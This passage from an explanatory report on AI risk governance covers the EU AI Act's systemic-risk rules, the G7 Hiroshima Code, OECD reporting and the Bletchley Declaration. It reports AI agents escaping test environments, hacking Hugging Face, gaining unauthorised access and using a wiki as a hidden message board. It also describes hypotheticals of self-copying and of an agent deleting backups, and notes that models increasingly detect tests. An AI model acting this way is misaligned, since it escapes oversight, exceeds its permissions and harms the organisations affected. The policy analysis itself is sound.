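The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission then has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page reproduces:

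- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on tests of capability, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
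- the number of registered end users.

The Act does not assign weights to these criteria, or to those for adding a use to Annex III. A model with modest training compute but millions of users could qualify, and so could an obscure one that does very well on biology tests.

### Contesting the classification

Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or once the provider knows that it will. Large training runs take months of planning, so a provider will often know before training ends.

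The provider can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and that, because of its specific characteristics, it doesn't pose systemic risks. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider bears the burden of proof and must base its argument on the model's capabilities. A developer might show that its model was trained on weather data with a very large amount of compute and performs poorly at all dangerous tasks. It would be harder to argue that a highly capable model is safe because it has good filters, since the additional duties are meant to require such safeguards.

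If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons.

### Working out the training compute

There is a common shortcut for estimating how much arithmetic it takes to train a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

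Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads. When the model makes its prediction, it performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only those active parameters count.

Take two models that each train on 15 trillion tokens, one with 500 billion active parameters and one with 30 billion.

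6 × 500 billion × 15 trillion = 4.5 × 10²⁵

6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁴

The first is at four and a half times the threshold, and the second is at about a quarter of it. A model trained on this much text crosses the threshold at roughly 111 billion active parameters.

The shortcut omits the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text to one another, as well as the computation used to generate synthetic training text. It also covers only the main training run, which developers now often follow with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. The Act's recitals count all computation meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

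That can change the result. Suppose the developer of the small model had the large one write eight trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens. Writing takes only the two operations per parameter, so

2 × 500 billion × 8 trillion = 8 × 10²⁴

and the small model's total rises from 2.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.07 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. A company that relied on the shortcut would have missed its duty to notify.

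### What the provider then has to do

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, releasing it or using it.
3. Record serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
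4. Protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattack.

So the probability and severity of harm matter for the second duty, although they play no part in the classification. Much the same is true of high-risk systems.

Article 55 leaves out much of the detail, such as which risks a provider has to look for. The EU Code of Practice supplies it. Independent experts drafted the Code, and until there are official technical standards, providers can use it to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

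### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The code requires signatories to treat four risks as systemic for every model in the category.

| Risk | What the provider has to assess |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model makes it much easier to acquire or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse |
| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
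| Cyber offence | Whether the model enables large and sophisticated attacks, for example on power grids |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model could distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do |

For weapons and cyberattacks, the risk depends mainly on how much the model adds to what people can already do without it. Suppose that 100 novices attempt a laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, and five succeed. If six out of another 100 succeed with the model's help, it has added little or nothing. If 40 succeed, it has made the task much easier for novices, even though every fact it supplied may already have been in a library.

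Loss of control is different because it can happen without anyone intending harm. Under the code, providers consider tendencies in the model itself, such as deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals or copying itself. Manipulation can come from the user or the model, and it is probably the hardest of the four risks to measure, since people change their minds for many reasons.

As with the payment network that might lose €1 trillion, there is a good case for making every provider look at these risks beforehand.

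Providers must also look for other systemic risks. They first list the risks their model could pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, using what they know about the model, similar models and past incidents. The code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and concentration of power. Providers then consider whether each risk has features of a systemic one, such as growing with the model's capability, spreading quickly or being hard to reverse.

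This search is open-ended, which is sensible for a technology whose dangers aren't all known. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category served a similar purpose. But apart from the four fixed risks, which it can't drop, the provider decides what goes on the final list, and every addition means more testing. The provider also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Under the code, it also assigns responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers this allocation.

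### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Critics of the threshold can point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Its V3 model, from December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the shortcut, that comes to

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

or a third of the threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which it built on V3 and which came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests of mathematics and programming. The law firm Pinsent Masons took up the question of what DeepSeek meant for the Act's compute rule.

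Better methods get more capability from the same amount of computation, so models below a fixed threshold can become more capable over time. Some of a model's ability comes from computation after release, when it works on a problem for minutes or hours before answering, and the threshold doesn't count this. It can also be too strict, because an inefficiently trained model may use 2 × 10²⁵ operations and still be less capable than one that used half as many.

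Defenders of the threshold reasonably reply that a regulator needs a number it can use early. A developer can calculate compute from its plans, but it can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Honest laboratories are also less likely to disagree about compute than about whether a model "matches" the best models. The threshold creates only a presumption, so a provider whose model exceeds it can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

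Compute is therefore a reasonable way to flag models, provided that someone also monitors those below the threshold. This depends on the Commission being willing to designate efficient models and having enough staff to find them. Article 51(3) also requires the Commission to change the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It hadn't done so by 27 July 2026, when the consolidated Act still had the original figure of 10²⁵.

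### Discrimination and interacting agents

A second criticism is that the definition fits spectacular disasters but misses harm that builds up from many small decisions. For example, if a model wrongly rejected one in 100 job applicants with foreign-sounding names, recruitment tools running on it would wrongly reject 100,000 people for every ten million such applicants they screened.

10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000

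That is 100,000 wrongful rejections. The harm affects fundamental rights and spreads along the value chain, so it meets two of the conditions in Article 3(65). But a much weaker model could have the same bias, in which case the risk isn't "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models.

Recital 110 supports a wider reading. It mentions harmful bias and discrimination, and it describes systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capability. The European Commission's announcement that enforcement had begun, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, also names threats to fundamental rights alongside the four fixed risks. A recital can help a court interpret a vague condition but can't remove it, so a provider could still argue that ordinary bias falls outside the definition.

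The gap matters less for recruitment tools than for systems Annex III doesn't list, such as a chatbot that gives worse everyday advice to people who write in a dialect. Annex III classes recruitment tools as high-risk, so their providers will have to deal with bias from December 2027.

Interacting AI agents are harder to deal with. An agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, and agents from different companies increasingly interact. For example, three firms' agents might trade electricity on the same market. Each behaves well in its developer's tests, but a small fall in price could make the first agent sell, which makes the second sell, and so on until the market collapses. No single model would have caused the collapse, and no developer could have found the problem by testing only its own model.

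The recital mentions both the effects of interaction and chain reactions that could affect a whole city, but Article 55 gives each provider duties for its own model without requiring anyone to test the combination. The criticism is strongest on this point. The code's open-ended search could lead a provider to consider other companies' agents, but the provider would need information that its competitors don't have to share.

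In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed a milder case, in which its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI could in principle have noticed this in its own records. If the agents had belonged to five providers, only an outsider such as the AI Office could have connected their actions.

### Who has signed the code

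In September 2026 the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the other signatories are small firms that may never train a model above the threshold, so the number of signatories is weak evidence of how many companies apply that chapter.

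Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code creates legal uncertainty and goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, as TechInformed noted, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot weren't on the September 2026 list either.

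Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. Meta, which refused to sign, must still assess systemic risk, but the AI Office has no agreed list of steps to check.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for a misleading answer to a request for information.

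The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), but it moved to formal requests for information quite quickly. The first went out on 24 August, and providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, the lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received requests, mostly companies that weren't already in informal contact with the office, according to Cornelißen.

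By then the AI Office had a more urgent problem in the security breaches AI models had caused that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

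Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It asked the companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had since changed in their risk assessments. The scientific panel helped write the questions.

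Loss of control was the first of the code's four risks to lead to a publicly known investigation of named companies. This is some evidence that the drafters were right to require providers to assess it, since a provider choosing its own list of risks in 2025 might have left it out as too speculative.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to do much more of this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, which is about one for each provider that received a request in August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. By October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

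No fine, restriction or recall appears to have followed by early December. The investigation may also face a legal obstacle. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that aren't yet on the market, and some lawyers argue that the AI Office therefore has no authority over the companies' internal tests.

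## What risks do the G7 Hiroshima documents name?

The Hiroshima documents cover models that never leave their developer's laboratory, which the AI Act may not. The G7 ask developers to identify and reduce risks at every stage of a system's life, starting well before release. They published the documents in October 2023, almost three years before the Commission could enforce the EU's rules on models. However, the documents are voluntary and leave most of the hard judgements to the organisations that follow them.

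### Three versions of the same eleven points

There are eleven Guiding Principles for developers, each with a short explanation. Under them, organisations should assess and reduce risks, watch for misuse after release, publish what their systems can and can't do, share information about incidents, have a risk management policy, and protect their systems from theft. They should also label AI-generated content, fund safety research, work on problems such as climate change and health, support technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

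The Hiroshima Code, published on the same day, turns each principle into an "action" and adds detail. For example, the third principle calls for transparency reports with "meaningful information", and the Code lists what those reports should include, such as the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing). The most important addition is a list, in Action 1, of seven risks that developers should look for.

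The third document is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*. Ministers adopted it in December 2023 as part of a larger package, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.) The document extends the eleven principles to everyone who provides or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate", and acknowledges that only developers can follow some of them. The doctor's practice, for example, can't guard the model inside its telephone system against theft, but it can tell the supplier that the system misses heart attacks.

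This version also has a twelfth principle, on responsible use, under which organisations should improve their own and others' digital literacy, including their understanding of how advanced AI can worsen existing risks or create new ones. At the practice, that might mean teaching receptionists which callers the system tends to misjudge.

### Four words for a serious risk

None of the three G7 documents defines risk or sorts systems into tiers. They say organisations should act in a way that is "commensurate to the risks". The developer of a CV-sorting tool can look up its duties under the AI Act, because Annex III lists that use. Under the Hiroshima Code, the developer first decides how risky the tool is and then how much to do about it, and the G7 provide no scale for either decision.

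The G7 do use stronger words for risks that matter more.

| Wording in the Hiroshima Code | What organisations should do |
|---|---|
| "Unreasonable risks" | Test systems and reduce risks so that the systems don't pose them |
| "Substantial risks to safety, security and human rights" | Avoid developing or deploying systems in ways that pose them |
| "Significant risks to safety and society" | Take particular care over documentation and transparency |
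| "Systemic risks" | Work with others to assess and reduce them, as a priority |

The G7 neither define nor rank these words, although they look a little like tiers. "Substantial" describes the size of a risk, but "unreasonable" may not, because a small risk can be unreasonable if someone could easily have removed it.

Suppose a chemistry assistant answers one in 1,000 requests for help making a poison. A stricter filter would cut that to one in 10,000 but would also refuse one in 20 legitimate questions from students and pharmacists. One developer might call the present risk unreasonable because a better filter exists, while another might keep the old filter because the new one would make the product much less useful, and both could say they follow the Code.

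### What the G7 call "not acceptable"

The Hiroshima documents come closest to a prohibition in a passage near the start of both the Principles for developers and the Code. There, the G7 say that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that weaken democratic values, badly harm people or communities, help terrorists, encourage crime or seriously endanger safety, security or human rights, and they call doing so "not acceptable".

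The two texts differ by one word, with "enable criminal misuse" in the Principles and "promote criminal misuse" in the Code. The Code's version is easier to comply with, because almost any capable tool enables some crime (an ordinary writing assistant can draft a fraudulent email), but few companies promote it. The G7 don't explain the difference.

The passage is about ways of developing and using AI, so it doesn't rule out any type of system. For example, it allows face recognition that unlocks its owner's phone, but a government agency that used the same technique to find and punish peaceful protesters would be undermining democratic values.

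The passage isn't a legal ban. No organisation has to endorse the Code, and no authority decides whether a system falls under it. There is also no penalty, whereas breaking one of the AI Act's bans can lead to a large fine. The wording is too loose for a court to apply. An inspector can find out whether an employer uses cameras to infer its staff's emotions, but people could disagree about what is "particularly harmful" to a community. Some of the conduct the passage describes, such as helping terrorists, is already a crime under national law. The passage is probably most useful to critics, who can quote it against a company that claims to follow the Code.

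### The seven risks in Action 1

Under Action 1, organisations designing tests "commit to devote attention to" a list of risks "as appropriate". Several items in the list closely follow promises that American AI companies made to the White House in July 2023.

The list begins with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, particularly from AI that lowers the barriers to making or using such weapons. For example, a small extremist group might have a published recipe for a nerve agent but keep producing failed batches. A model that identified the mistake from the group's description would remove the only obstacle keeping the group harmless, even if it revealed no secret.

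The next risk is offensive cyber capabilities. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's booking software can help the hospital's technicians fix it or help an extortionist lock the patient records. This is the only item where the G7 add that the capability has useful applications and might be appropriate to include in a system.

Risks to health and safety include the effects of connecting AI to tools and other systems. For example, a water company might let an AI agent control its pumps. If the agent mistook a broken sensor's reading for a real fall in chlorine, it could add far too much. Without control of the pumps, the model could only have given someone a wrong answer, so tests of the model alone could easily miss the danger.

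The fourth item is about models that copy themselves or train other models. The G7 do not say what harm they expect from this behaviour. An agent with access to its developer's cloud account might copy itself to a rented server, where the copy would keep running after the original was switched off. Training other models can be ordinary, as when a large model writes training text for a small one, but the small model may pick up the large one's biases.

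The Code also lists societal risks and risks to individuals and communities, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy law. For example, a model that summarises staff appraisals might describe women as "helpful" and men as "decisive" on the same evidence. A manager who relied on the summaries would promote fewer women, even though no single summary was obviously false.

Threats to democratic values and human rights have their own entry, which covers disinformation and mentions privacy again. For example, a mining company could have a model write 5,000 letters supporting a new quarry, each apparently from a different resident. Councillors who read them would badly misjudge what the town wants.

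Finally, the G7 include the risk that one event sets off a chain reaction affecting up to a whole city, field of activity or community. For example, if most freight companies at a port used the same model to check customs papers, a faulty update could make it reject valid ones. Lorries might then queue for miles, and three days later factories inland might stop for lack of parts.

These seven items include hazards, such as self-replication, and harms, such as discrimination, as well as chain reactions, which are a way for harm to spread, whatever caused it. The categories therefore overlap. The water company's accident belongs under health and safety, and also under chain reactions if it closes a city's hospitals and schools. The overlap matters little in a checklist, since a danger that appears twice is harder to overlook. But it would make the list a poor basis for statistics, because two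 companies could record the same accident under different headings.

The words "as appropriate" also let an organisation skip items. For example, the developer of a model that only translates weather reports has a good reason not to test it for help with nerve agents. The G7 leave the same decision to developers of general-purpose assistants, who don't have that reason to skip the test.

### Risks outside the list

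Three more risks appear in later actions of the Hiroshima Code, separately from the testing in Action 1.

Action 6 deals with the security of model weights, or parameters. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model, so a thief could remove its safeguards and nobody could recall the copy. The G7 want developers to keep weights in a secure environment with limited access and to watch for insider threats. They are concerned about "unsanctioned release" and "unauthorized access". Neither term covers a company that deliberately publishes its own weights, although criminals could misuse the published model in much the same way as a stolen one.

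The G7 provisions on intellectual property can both help and hinder copyright holders. Under Action 11, developers should have safeguards that respect copyright, which would help a novelist who doesn't want a model to reproduce her books. Under Action 4, reports about risks and incidents should also protect intellectual property, and a developer could cite this when it withholds details of its training data. The novelist may need those details to find out whether the developer used her books.

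The Code mentions environmental and climate impacts only briefly, in Action 8, among the risks that organisations should "work to proactively manage". An example would be a data centre that takes its cooling water from a town during a drought. The Code has no provision for measuring or publishing how much water or energy a system uses. Action 9 describes the climate crisis as a problem that AI should help to solve.

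### The OECD's questionnaire

The G7 had promised tools to monitor the Code, and in 2024, under Italy's presidency, they asked the OECD to develop one. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* records that participants wanted the OECD to explain key terms and worried about the confidentiality of their answers. The finished reporting framework opened in February 2025. It had 39 questions in seven sections, and the OECD publishes the answers.

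The first question in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* is how the reporting organisation defines or classifies different types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". The G7 told developers to avoid unreasonable risks but did not define them, and the OECD then asked the developers for a definition. This is a good way to learn what companies mean by the phrase, but it also lets each company set the standard for its own conduct.

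Other questions in the section cover how the organisation finds vulnerabilities and misuse, how it tests whether a system is ready to leave development, and whether it learns from incident reports, including those from other organisations. Publication does not require an independent check of the answers. According to the OECD, the 2025 rules required the organisation to attest that its answers were accurate to the best of its knowledge.

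Anthropic (2025) answered the question about classification with a link to a section of its Transparency Hub. Linking saves the company from maintaining two accounts of the same policy, but if the company later changes the page, readers can't tell what it said in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues found that about a third of the reports used links extensively.

They counted 24 reports by late November 2025. Japanese organisations wrote nine and American organisations seven. Canada and Germany had two each, while Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. Britain, France and Italy, three of the seven countries that wrote the Code, had none. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. The reports were nine to 60 pages long.

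### How organisations classify risks in practice

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, by Perset and Fialho Esposito, analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, organisations broadly followed existing frameworks such as the OECD AI Principles and the EU AI Act to classify risks. Some companies apparently took their categories from the Act, which has risk tiers, although the G7 had left tiers out of the Code.

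Developers of highly capable models also used capability thresholds. A company might decide before training that a model needs stronger security and filters before release if it can guide a novice through a certain stage of growing a virus. Unlike the AI Act's compute threshold, a capability threshold depends on what the model can do in a test. But the company chooses the test and the passing score, so two companies could get the same result and respond differently.

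Large firms concentrated on systemic risks and smaller ones on problems in their own sector. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, which covers the first 19 reports, gives societal bias and large-scale misuse as examples of systemic risks. The AI Act's definition is narrower and includes only risks specific to the most capable models. A company could therefore use "systemic risk" in its Hiroshima report for something the Act may not cover.

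Bogen and colleagues were more critical of the reports. Thirteen of the 24 described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one was mainly about specific models, so the reports are hard to compare. Most didn't clearly separate what the organisation already did from what it planned to do. They also described tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and a statement like "We red-team our models" could mean two people testing for an afternoon or 50 specialists testing for a month.

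The questionnaire was partly at fault, since many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" and a company could answer yes without saying much more. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it was published. Those ties would, if anything, bias the study in the companies' favour, so I see little reason to discount its criticism.

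### Version 2.0 and the G7's later work

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency. Version 2.0 has separate tracks for model developers, application developers and deployers, and it covers AI agents. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see what each one means by it.

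More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete a report, according to the OECD (2026). Many were French, including the AI developer Mistral AI and the Paris transport operator RATP, and one was a preparatory school. The list also included OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic and Google were not on it, though both had reported in 2025 and organisations could report without pledging.

Organisations were slow to report on their pledges. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, from 23 November 2026, counts 31 submissions between June and September, compared with 25 in the whole of 2025. The OECD's next full analysis will include reports received by 15 January 2027.

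The results on agents are the most informative so far. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, and that 20 of those 26 have specific practices for identifying the risks. The G7 named system interaction and tool use as a risk in 2023, but three years later only eight of the 26 describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the other systems it connects to. The water company would need this kind of assessment. The other 18 organisations may do it without mentioning it.

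Researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared Version 2.0 with EU law in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. They found that 80% of Version 2.0's questions touch on EU requirements, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with them.

0.80 × 0.58 ≈ 0.46

So a company that has completed its EU paperwork can reuse some of it for a little under half of the questionnaire. The remaining questions either match EU requirements poorly or have no EU equivalent.

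Japan, which held the G7 presidency when the Hiroshima process began, has continued to recruit supporters. By January 2026, 57 countries and one region had joined its Friends Group, whose members endorse the process's aims. The group has an action plan for 2026, according to CAIDP. All this has widened participation and improved the reporting, but the list of risks seems unchanged. The G7 promised to review the Code "as necessary", and in November 2026 the OECD was still linking to the 2023 text.

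### Should developers choose their own risks?

A flexible text has advantages. The G7 started the process in May 2023 and had a code by the end of October, which would have been nearly impossible if members had first had to agree on tiers and thresholds. A telecoms operator and a developer of the most advanced models can both use the code. The OECD could add agents to the questionnaire 15 months after launch, while the EU had to pass an amending law to ban AI-generated intimate images. The reports are also public, so customers and researchers can read them. Some participants told the OECD that writing one had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

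The complaint is that developers can leave out risks that are inconvenient or hard to test. Anthropic's choices are a useful example because the company explains them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), Anthropic treated weapons of mass destruction and AI that carries out AI research by itself as the two most pressing catastrophic risks. It kept cyber operations under evaluation. After consulting experts, it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood".

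That reason is defensible, and Anthropic gave it openly. But the EU Code of Practice, written under much the same uncertainty, makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Anthropic signed the code, so in Europe it has to examine a risk that it could leave out of its own commitments. Research and testing are useful even for a danger that may be too poorly understood for a precise threshold.

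Companies also have an incentive not to test their models for risks. Suppose two developers have equally persuasive models. One publishes an experiment in which its model changed the minds of 15 out of 100 volunteers on a political question, while the other runs no experiment. Both can say that they follow the Hiroshima Code, but the more careful company looks worse because it published its result.

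Participants in the OECD's first round strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty. They were probably right, since the reports are so uneven that a ranking might put the second developer first. But the problem comes from letting companies answer different questions. If both developers had to report on persuasion, the second would have to run the experiment or admit that it hadn't.

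I think the case for flexibility in methods is good, because nobody yet knows the best way to test for manipulation and a firm of eight people can't run the same programme as Google. The case is much weaker for letting the developer of a highly capable model choose whether to look for a serious risk at all. The Code could address this and stay voluntary. Every developer that reports would have to give a reason for each of the seven risks it skipped, which the developer of the weather translator could do in a sentence.

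## What did the Bletchley Declaration treat as a risk?

Two days after the G7 gave developers a list of dangers to look for, a larger group of governments met at Bletchley Park and agreed on a short text that set out which risks worried them and which of those they would work on together. It had no list of tests and no risk tiers. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain had called the summit to find the next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, which explains much of the Declaration's content.

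### Everyday risks and frontier risks

The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK Government, describes two groups of risks. The first comes from AI that people already meet in daily life, for example when they look for housing, apply for a job or go to court. For this group, the Declaration mentions human rights, fairness, bias, privacy, accountability and human oversight, along with AI that manipulates content or produces deceptive content. A doctor's telephone system that keeps callers with certain accents waiting would belong in this group.

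The Declaration's other group of risks consists of "particular safety risks" at the "frontier" of AI. The frontier includes general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", and equally advanced narrow systems that could cause harm. For example, a narrow model that designs proteins might help someone design a toxin.

The word "today's" is ambiguous. It could mean November 2023, in which case many ordinary models have since met the threshold, or it could mean whenever the text is read, in which case the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, as it does in the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. The second reading is more likely, because the countries also promised to keep their understanding of the risks up to date as capabilities grow.

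The two groups differ most in what the governments promised to do about them. The governments called the everyday issues "critically important", affirmed the urgency of dealing with them, and welcomed the work of existing international bodies. They also resolved to cooperate on "the broad range of risks posed by AI", but set out no programme for doing so.

The Bletchley Declaration set an agenda for addressing frontier risks. Participating countries would identify shared dangers and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each country would also develop its own risk-based policies, including more transparency from developers, ways to measure and test models, and more expertise inside government. The countries supported an international research network on frontier safety and agreed to meet again in 2024.

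### Misuse, loss of control and poor understanding

The countries gave two causes of frontier risk, and the EU later used almost the same words in a recital of the AI Act. One is intentional misuse, as when a criminal uses a model to write software that locks a hospital's files. The other is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A system is aligned if it pursues what people actually want. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut its storage costs, and the agent deletes all the backups. Nobody misused the agent, and it did cut costs, but the company would have forbidden deleting the backups if it had thought of the possibility.

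Some harms, such as when the telephone system misclassifies a heart attack as indigestion, involve neither misuse nor loss of control in the usual sense. The everyday group can include this case because "safety" is also on its list. The Declaration doesn't mention job losses, which are harder to place because they can happen when everyone uses AI as intended and it works well.

The Bletchley Declaration attributes these risks to the capabilities of frontier models, which "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". A language model picks up chemistry from its training text rather than being programmed with it, and the developer finds out how much it has learned by asking it questions. Even if 1,000 questions about poisons produce no dangerous answer, a month after release someone may find a way of asking that does. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the developer doesn't know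 some of the scenarios, let alone their probabilities.

Later evidence supports the governments on this point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how a model will perform in real use. Models had also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A developer could therefore test a model thoroughly and still miss a dangerous ability.

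The countries were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also included disinformation, but described it slightly differently, as a risk that frontier AI may "amplify". Propaganda existed before AI, but a good model might let an office that once needed 50 writers to run 500 fake accounts run many thousands. Deceptive content therefore appears among both the everyday and the frontier risks, and the Declaration gives no way to decide which group a particular fake video belongs to.

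The Bletchley Declaration states that the most significant capabilities of AI models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This sentence describes how severe the harm could be but not how likely it is, so a government that put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and another that put it at one in a million could both accept it.

### Why China, the United States and the EU could all agree

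Agreement was also easier because the countries didn't have to classify risks in the same way. They recognised that each of them should consider "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, which could include classifying risks, "where appropriate", according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The agenda for frontier AI also refers to national circumstances, so this flexibility applies to both groups of risks.

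The EU can therefore ban employers from using software to infer their staff's emotions while another country that endorsed the Declaration subsidises that software, and neither contradicts the Declaration. A government could also treat criticism of itself as disinformation, because the Declaration does not define that word either.

In November 2023, the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and President Biden had just signed an executive order that required AI firms to report the risks of their technology, as ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* noted. A common classification of risk would have forced the EU, the United States and China to reconcile very different legal systems. Instead, they agreed that some dangers were serious enough to study together, which required little of them.

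Fewer countries joined the more practical commitments. On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China, met AI companies to discuss testing models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at the University of Cambridge, told ITPro that he hoped the next summit would establish which standards had to be international and which could be left to each country.

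### Did frontier dangers crowd out present harms?

Critics often said the summit drew attention to catastrophes that might happen and away from harm that was already happening. The agenda and Britain's presentation of the result give this criticism some support. In the Declaration, the countries affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of addressing the everyday issues. The UK government's press release from the same day, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), covered these issues in a single sentence, in which countries "also noted" risks beyond frontier AI, including bias and privacy.

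But Rashik Parmar, head of BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, was pleased that the declaration dealt with current problems at all. He gave disinformation as an example, which he considered more pressing than "speculation about existential risk".

Defenders of the Declaration can point out that the countries called the everyday issues "critically important", and that other organisations had worked on bias and privacy for years. Far fewer had worked on whether a model could help someone make a virus. A two-day summit can't cover everything, so it made sense to focus on the neglected subject.

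This is a good argument for dividing the work, but it depends on the other organisations doing their share. Suppose a tenant-screening system wrongly rejects people with foreign names in a country with no law against it. That country's government could endorse the whole Declaration, attend every later summit and still do nothing about the system. The countries promised to keep studying frontier risks, but not to check whether anyone was dealing with the other risks.

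### Seoul names two severe risks

Governments produced two main texts at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. Leaders of the EU and the ten countries that took part in the second day at Bletchley agreed the Seoul Declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement the next day. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but joined neither agreement. The countries listed in the ministers' statement didn't include Brazil or Ireland, which had also been at Bletchley, but did include two newcomers, Mexico and New Zealand.

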